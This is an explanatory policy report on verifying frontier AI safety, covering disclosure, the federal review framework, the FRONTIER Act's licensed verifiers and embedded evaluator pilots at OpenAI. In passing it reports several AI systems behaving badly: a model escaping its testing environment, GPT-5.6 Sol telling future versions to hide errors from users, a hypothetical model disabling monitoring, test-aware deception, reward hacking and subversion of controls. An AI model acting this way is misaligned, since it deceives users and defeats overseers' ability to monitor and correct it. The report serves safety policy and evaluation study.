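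Courts sometimes act on what companies have told the public. California's suit against OpenAI alleges, among other things, that the company misled people about its safeguards. Investors also get some frank warnings. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. But such a general warning does little to help an investor decide whether a particular model is safe.

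The main difficulty is that readers cannot judge a result without being able to check it. A published score of 21 out of 50 looks the same whether the testers spent a month on the model or an afternoon. Desai worries that customers will mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system, and she wants reports to state what the assessors left out.

Many of the people at risk also can't influence developers through the market. A hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer, so it would have no contract to cancel. It could sue, but only after the damage was done. California's suit came four months after the Hugging Face breach.

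Disclosure would work better if companies had to publish the evidence that outsiders produce. The accord does not require them to publish the auditor's report, so the public may have only a company's word that it passed the audit.

### The federal review framework

The federal government does examine some models before release, through a voluntary process that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

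1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

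The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. It was softened several times before it was final. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the administration shelved a previous version after officials and companies raised concerns about innovation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order as an important step.

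This process could make up for some weaknesses of self-assessment. Government testers may know about attack methods that no private evaluator has seen, and developers do not pay them. But the order defines covered models only by their cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make a biological weapon would not be covered.

Outsiders have also had difficulty learning how the process works. The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a government briefing, and that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) noted that open-source developers were largely absent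 from the preview. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*.

The day before, 28 organisations had written to Trump to ask for its release. The letter's signatories range from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accept that the government may need to keep some portions secret, but they want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules.

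The signatories also fear that the government could use the process to restrict public access to models. The order gives the government no power to block a release, so whether it could do this depends on how much pressure companies feel to take part, which outsiders can't judge without the text.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed it only "very partly". The Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing its safety reports on some AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. According to América TeVé, officials there have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or bury findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

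### Foreign rivals and the firmness of promises

The administration's broadest argument is that mandatory checks might help China overtake the United States in AI without making the world safer. It argues that the country that leads in AI will gain a large economic and military advantage. Mandatory checks take time and money, and American law cannot impose them on Chinese companies working at home. Trump's short version, quoted in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, is "Whoever wins AI wins." His June order promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

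How much a mandate would slow developers depends on its design. A law that required official approval before every launch might delay products by months, but Illinois's annual audit does not hold up releases. The administration itself regards a wait of up to 30 days as reasonable, at least for companies that volunteer. Mandates can also apply to foreign developers, since the EU's rules cover any company that puts a covered model on the European market.

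Competition also weakens voluntary promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

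One can defend the change on the grounds that the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on. Anthropic also made the new policy public, as the case for disclosure requires. But the pledge would have mattered most in a close race, and Anthropic removed it for just that situation. Companies do sometimes delay work against their commercial interest without a legal order, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work on Astra. Anthropic's decision also doesn't show that companies will drop easier promises, such as hiring an auditor. It does suggest that outsiders should not count on a voluntary promise once keeping it would let a rival get ahead.

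On 9 September 2026, twenty days before it signed the accord, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A common rule could reassure each developer that its domestic rivals were bearing the same costs. It could also relieve developers of differing state laws. EY describes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require third-party audits of frontier developers and override state laws on model development for three years. In June, EY thought Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026.

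## The case for mandatory independent verification

Supporters of mandatory verification think a company has too much money at stake to be the only judge of its own model, so they want the law to require an outside check. Their most detailed proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress has not passed it. The bill would create licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

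### Why supporters want a legal duty

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors appeal mostly to public confidence. Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, said that Americans "deserve confidence that the most powerful models are being developed responsibly" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Erin Houchin, a Republican, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and said that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The sponsors also promise developers a single national standard and limit the heaviest duties to a few companies.

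Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why self-assessment fails. Developers cannot foresee every way that outsiders might misuse a model, and close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts. A company that wants to launch on time may also press its safety staff to test less or approve a model early. Publishing the results does not solve this, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

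The paper cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, both of which found problems that developers fixed before release. But those developers had volunteered for testing, so the tests are better evidence for outside checks than for making them mandatory.

The argument for mandatory audits is that some developers would not volunteer for them. If audits are optional, a careless developer can avoid the cost and still make the same safety claims as a careful one. The careful developer is then at a financial disadvantage, and the public remains exposed to risks from the careless developer's systems. Auditors who work with every developer could also spread good methods among them.

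The paper relies largely on incentives, such as insurance and government purchasing rules, to get companies to accept audits. Its lead author's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, goes further and supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

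The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
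| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Registration, a public framework, an annual compliance audit and regular summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would therefore not need an audit or an IVO assessment, however capable its models were. This is odd for a law about catastrophic risk, since the laboratory might be using its best model only internally.

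The annual audit closely follows the one in Illinois, though it gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The auditor decides whether the company substantially complied with its own framework, while the IVO decides whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. An IVO could therefore reject a weak hacking test even if the company's own rules allowed it.

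The company must give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The company may set only narrowly tailored security conditions, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on its work. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. Its assessment covers internal use as well as release.

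A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. An IVO can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out not to control risk acceptably. It keeps its licence despite such a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, though it may also lead them to report too many.

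The bill also closes two gaps in the state laws. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with building a cyber weapon, which can cover attacks that a human directs.

### A worked example

Suppose Congress passes the bill as introduced, and it becomes law on 1 March 2027. A developer called Alder has trained a model above the computing threshold. Over the past 36 months, Alder has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, which puts it in the top tier. The dates below are the latest the bill allows, except those of invented events.

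1. **28 August 2027.** The Under Secretary issues rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs.
2. **1 March 2028.** Alder registers, publishes its framework and hires a compliance auditor.
3. **1 December 2028.** Alder hires an IVO, because the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients a year earlier.
4. **1 June 2029.** The IVO delivers its first report, which finds that Alder's cyber tests are too weak. Alder has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion of the answer. Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.
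5. **10 September 2029.** The IVO tests a new model that Alder uses internally. It determines that the model can break into hospital networks unaided, has begun to disable Alder's monitoring and poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
6. **13 September 2029.** The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within the 72-hour limit. A supplemental report to the government and Alder follows within the week.
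7. **14 September 2029.** The Secretary issues a provisional emergency order that bars Alder from using the model outside an isolated test environment. The Secretary would normally have to give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too urgent.
8. **24 September 2029.** Alder asks for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary has 30 days to rule.
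9. **29 October 2029.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding. Alder can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Disobeying the order would cost Alder up to $10 million a day, which is more than its average daily revenue of about $5.5 million. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Refusing the IVO's request for records could cost $1 million a day, so the total would exceed the largest fine in the state laws within four days.

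The emergency powers are strong, but a political appointee controls them. The IVO must refer the danger to the Secretary, who need only consider acting on it. An administration that prefers self-policing could decline to act on a well-founded warning.

Alder could also have refused to improve its tests in June. The bill fines companies that ignore an IVO's report, withhold records or mislead the government, but it does not make an unacceptable level of risk a violation in itself. Unless the danger was imminent, Alder would face only an adverse opinion, a public summary and whatever pressure followed. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". These might require companies to reduce an unacceptable risk, but the phrase could refer only to the IVOs' own failings.

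The scheme could also start slowly. In this example, Alder's first IVO report arrives 27 months after the bill becomes law, while models' hacking skills have improved sharply within a few months.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how well supported a conclusion is. At higher levels, the auditor verifies more. The company that scored 21 out of 50 on its hacking tasks can illustrate the levels.

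**AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. For example, the auditor might run its own hacking tasks but accept the company's word that the model it received was the version without refusals.

AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. The auditor might check the claim about refusals against the test logs, interview staff to learn who chose to allow only one attempt, and find out whether the company uses a stronger model internally.

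An AAL-3 audit would check more of the assumptions about the company's systems and decision-making. The auditor would need enough direct evidence to catch subtle errors, such as a fault in the software that scored the tasks.

AAL-4 would require enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company. The auditor would have to establish that nobody had altered the logs or concealed a more dangerous model.

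The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible and calls for research and trials to make them so.

The FRONTIER Act does not use these levels, but an IVO with the access the Act provides could probably reach something like AAL-2. That would be enough to catch the weak hacking test. It might not catch a company determined to deceive its IVO, so the bill has to rely on penalties to deter deception.

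Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since a model can change within days of an audit. The bill has a version of this, which gives an IVO seven days to report the change once it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

### Testing by the government

Some supporters of mandatory checks want the government to do the testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and those that released one without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress could achieve much the same by making CAISI's voluntary tests compulsory.

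Government testers do not depend on developers for fees and can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. They would also examine a model before release, whereas the FRONTIER Act does not require a developer to wait for its IVO before launching. The timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

But a test tied to release does little about models a company uses only internally, whereas an IVO would monitor those continuously. Official testers may also lack the staff and speed to keep up with several companies' launches, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors. A wider House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI by statute, under a director who would oversee evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы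 в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present budget. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains neither provision.

A government that tested models itself could also bury unwelcome findings for political reasons more easily than one that received an IVO's report, because the developer must also publish a redacted version of that report. The two approaches could be combined, with the government testing for weapons-related abilities before release and IVOs covering everything that happens inside the company.

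### What counts as acceptable risk

The IVO's central judgement is whether a company's safeguards are acceptable, a term the FRONTIER Act defines loosely. Under the Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

This standard could permit large risks. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, or an average of 100 deaths a year. If the IVO also expects medical research with the model to save 1,000 lives a year, the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes. Most people would probably want a say before a company took such a risk on their behalf. The model would pass even if the company had turned down a cheap safeguard that would have halved the danger, because the definition requires only that benefits exceed risks.

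Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack with much confidence. Two careful IVOs might produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and a developer would prefer the IVO with the lower estimate.

Supporters can reply that the alternatives are no more precise. OpenAI puts no number on acceptable risk either, and it judges its own safeguards. Courts already apply the equally vague standard of reasonable care, and their decisions clarify it over time. The bill has a similar way to clarify its standard, since the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for both frameworks and assessments and approve each IVO's methods in advance.

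These replies justify leaving the details to regulation, but not relying on a simple comparison of benefits and risks. A better definition might also set an upper limit on risk and require any further safeguard whose burden is small relative to the protection it gives.

### The shortage of verifiers

No licensed IVO can exist until the law creates the licence, and few organisations do comparable work now. The bill partly allows for this by starting the IVO duty only a year after the Under Secretary licenses an IVO that has capacity for clients, and by letting IVOs subcontract specialised work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the market was growing and whether IVOs were independent.

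The delayed start avoids forcing companies to hire incompetent verifiers, but the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed nobody. That could happen because no applicant was good enough, or because the administration did not want the scheme to work. A deadline after which a government body had to do the assessments would prevent the administration from blocking the scheme by withholding licenses.

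IVOs would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work or have worked for the developers. A strict reading of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" might exclude the best candidates, while a loose one might let firms get licenses even if they hope to sell developers other services.

### Liability shields

The bill gives IVOs broad protection from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk comes about, its victims generally cannot sue a licensed IVO that assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an attack cost a hospital $50 million but harmed no patients, the hospital could not recover anything from a careless IVO.

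Without legal immunity, there might be no independent verification organisations (IVOs) at all, because a small testing firm could not survive a billion-dollar claim and might find no insurer willing to cover one. But with immunity, the main penalty for an IVO that does poor work in good faith is losing its licence.

The bill gives developers no such protection, so the hospital could still sue the company that built the model. Some other proposals, such as the first draft of California's SB 813, would provide it. They are attractive because a company might volunteer for a demanding check if passing it reduced its legal risk.

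A liability shield would protect a developer that passed a weak check as much as one that passed a good check. Suppose a developer, Alder, faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $20 billion for an attack, an expected cost of $200 million a year. A new safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance would be worth buying, because it would cut that expected cost by $100 million. But if passing an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) freed Alder from liability, the safeguard would save it nothing, and Alder would have no financial reason to buy it unless the IVO required it. Public safety would then depend almost entirely on how good the IVO was.

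Liability is also an imperfect deterrent, because a company that cannot pay $20 billion may go bankrupt instead. Defenders of a liability shield could add conditions to it, such as withdrawing it from a company that concealed evidence from its verifier.

A liability shield makes more sense in a voluntary scheme, where it gives companies a reason to take part. Under a mandate they have to take part anyway, so lawmakers would be giving up victims' claims for very little. More modestly, lawmakers could let a developer use a favourable audit as evidence in court that it took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues see this as a benefit of auditing, and the court could still ask how thorough the audit was.

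### State laws and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could probably still go ahead.

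Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June opposing the three-year freeze on state laws in the earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The July bill covers a narrower subject, but its pre-emption of state law has no end date.

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned that differing state rules would burden smaller businesses most. This argument is weaker when applied to rules on frontier audits, which affect very few small businesses.

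The trade might still be good for safety, because an IVO would judge more than Illinois's auditors do. But states would lose the power to respond if the federal scheme failed. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allowed a company to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the federal duties would not apply to it. The states could not impose their own duties in those three areas, so only Congress could close the gap.

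The sponsors are now changing this part of the bill. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline under which state laws that are more protective than the federal law would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This "floor preemption" would let Illinois keep any stricter duties, though someone would have to decide which of two quite different audits protected people more. The full text was still unpublished ten days later.

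LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and shows no further action as of early September. Vedomosti reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, hopes the House will approve AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it.

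They would do so in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That probably makes an audit requirement more likely and broad pre-emption less likely, but President Trump could still veto any bill that passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

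## The case for placing evaluators inside companies

A company can let outside evaluators work on its premises without waiting for Congress. Supporters of this arrangement, which they call embedding, think people who test a model from outside arrive too late and see too little. They want evaluators to spend weeks or months at a developer, read the same records as its safety staff and speak freely with those staff. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised similar arrangements. OpenAI announced its first four pilots in November, on narrower terms than its chief executive had described.

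### Too late and too shallow

Companies have usually brought in outside reviewers shortly before the public launch, after post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves). TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* and El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos* both describe this as too late to catch misbehaviour that begins in training, or to watch for risks while staff use the model internally. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some outside teams early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), but that work still took place in the run-up to a launch.

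OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who tested only the released model might never have learned of this. But OpenAI itself published the finding, so the case is stronger evidence for examining models during training than for having outsiders do it.

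TecnoAndroid also reports that many researchers think OpenAI could have avoided the Hugging Face breach if outside observers had been permanently present. That is hard to know, because an observer would have had to notice that the test environment was badly isolated and then persuade OpenAI, whose executives had reportedly dismissed warnings from their own staff, to act.

The complaint about shallow testing mostly concerns models that can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that such a model, if also capable of deception, could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning will notice if it writes that it suspects a test, but sometimes it leaves no written sign. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have white-box access, so that they can steer the model (alter its activations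 while it runs) and see whether it behaves differently when it is less inclined to treat the situation as a test.

An interface could allow much of that, though. A better reason for embedding evaluators is that some questions are about how the company made the model, and more testing cannot answer them. TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. A model that lets people switch it off during a test may have learned to accept being switched off, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that kind of test. An evaluator needs the training data to tell which.

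METR worked more closely with the companies in two earlier projects. For one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, so that the timing of outside review would not depend on launch dates. This addresses much of the complaint that outside evaluations come too late, without placing evaluators inside the companies. But METR depended on what the developers chose to share and needed their approval to publish non-public details.

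The other project came closer to embedding. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. People with access only to OpenAI's public products could hardly have examined an internal monitoring system, so this is some of the best evidence that embedding finds problems other tests cannot.

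### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals did. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describes this as a pledge of "employee-level access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase as "employee-like access".

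Neither phrase is exact. A new sales recruit and a senior safety researcher are both employees, but they can open very different files. Employees also work under a manager and a confidentiality agreement, and an independent evaluator presumably should not do so on the same terms. Still, most people would take "employee-like" to mean the evaluator can read ordinary internal messages, talk to staff without asking permission and stay for more than a few weeks.

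### The open letter's five conditions

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what they think would make embedded evaluation credible. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of METR and Transluce. Both organizations later agreed to take part in OpenAI's pilots, so some signatories had a professional interest in the terms. The Forum also publishes a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work.

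They ask every frontier developer to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes any payment depend on what they find.
2. **Several organisations.** Each company takes in more than one, with expertise in different kinds of risk, and encourages them to make their disagreements known.
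3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact for a limited time only, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company may not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding must be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
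5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. The company may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The condition on access removes most of the vagueness in Altman's phrase by naming the employees whose access the evaluators should match. It is also likely to be the hardest condition for companies to accept, because those employees see some of a company's most valuable secrets. CNA reports that AI companies worry embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

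### Two designs for the work

Access is useful only if evaluators know what they are looking for. Apollo Research and METR have each designed an assessment, and the assessments differ in how much the evaluator decides in advance.

Apollo checks particular claims about safety. A developer that wants to show that a model is safe can write a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, and Apollo tests claims on which such an argument would rest. Its subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, doing what the developer intends. OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi quotes it, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

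- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The claims are more useful together than separately. Suppose Apollo finds that part of the training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, yet the evaluations show nothing wrong. The model may never have picked up the habit, or the evaluations may be too weak to reveal it. Records of internal use would help to settle which is true, but only if monitors can spot the relevant reasoning. The claim about detectability therefore affects how far anyone can trust the evidence for the other claims.

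A specific claim is easier to disprove than a general assurance, and the company can tell which records an evaluator needs to check it. But the evaluator may never look at a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about.

METR's October 2026 proposal for "alignment assessments" is broader. It begins with a wide survey of how a developer's models misbehave, and Mother Jones describes its aim as understanding the worst plausible outcomes of the developer's AI agents. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. For independent experiments, METR would ideally like access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

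METR's design is more likely to find problems that the company has missed. It also requires much more trust, because METR cannot say beforehand which records a broad survey will need. A company that wants to limit access will prefer Apollo's design, and OpenAI narrowed METR's.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. They are Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI has also published protocols that cover scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. Each assessment starts with an agreed scope, and OpenAI then grants access according to what the assessment needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI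 safety agreement with four firms*, access across the four can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

The table draws on the announcements and press reports. "Reinforcement learning" is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. "Reward hacking" means getting the reward without properly doing the task.

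| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and would anyone detect it? | How do models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors may have missed? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What can a model's internals reveal about undesired behaviour during training? |
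| Length | Four months, with six people | No length reported | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended for early 2027 | No length reported |
| Systems and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and monitoring records, all for that one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety case documents | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
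| Talking to staff | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | No specific rule reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No specific rule reported, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not because it is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

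The METR pilot may grow. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the summer exercise, but they have not settled its scope. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

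Suppose an OpenAI engineer who is not on the authorised list approaches an Apollo evaluator and says that her team has been ignoring alerts from a monitoring system. Under Apollo's rules on talking to staff, the evaluator has to inform OpenAI before they discuss it in any depth. If they do discuss it, Apollo cannot publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the alert records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

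The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an evaluator could otherwise publish office gossip as a finding. But the engineer may not want her employer to know she spoke, and if she keeps quiet, Apollo may not know which records to ask for.

### How the pilots compare with the pledge and the letter

The pilots do not give evaluators the access that Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Employees also usually stay longer than six weeks, or even four months.

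Against the letter's conditions, the pilots do better on some than on others.

Transluce accepts no payment and keeps editorial control, while OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The letter does not rule that out, and some screening seems unavoidable. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The same newsletter relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work may still be closer to consulting than to outside assessment.

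OpenAI chose four organisations with expertise, which largely meets the condition on variety. But all four work on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) or on monitoring models. None of the pilots tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, though the signatories wanted evaluators across a range of priority risks. The four scopes also overlap only partly, so the evaluators will have few chances to reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

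Apollo and Transluce have better terms on transparency than METR and Redwood had in the summer. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version of its report to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI's managers, it can take its concerns directly to that committee.

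Transluce still cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit because supporters of embedding want evaluators inside companies partly to learn about models that outsiders cannot test. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, the finding would reach the committee but not the public. Transluce's agreement also lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", a wider category than the letter allows.

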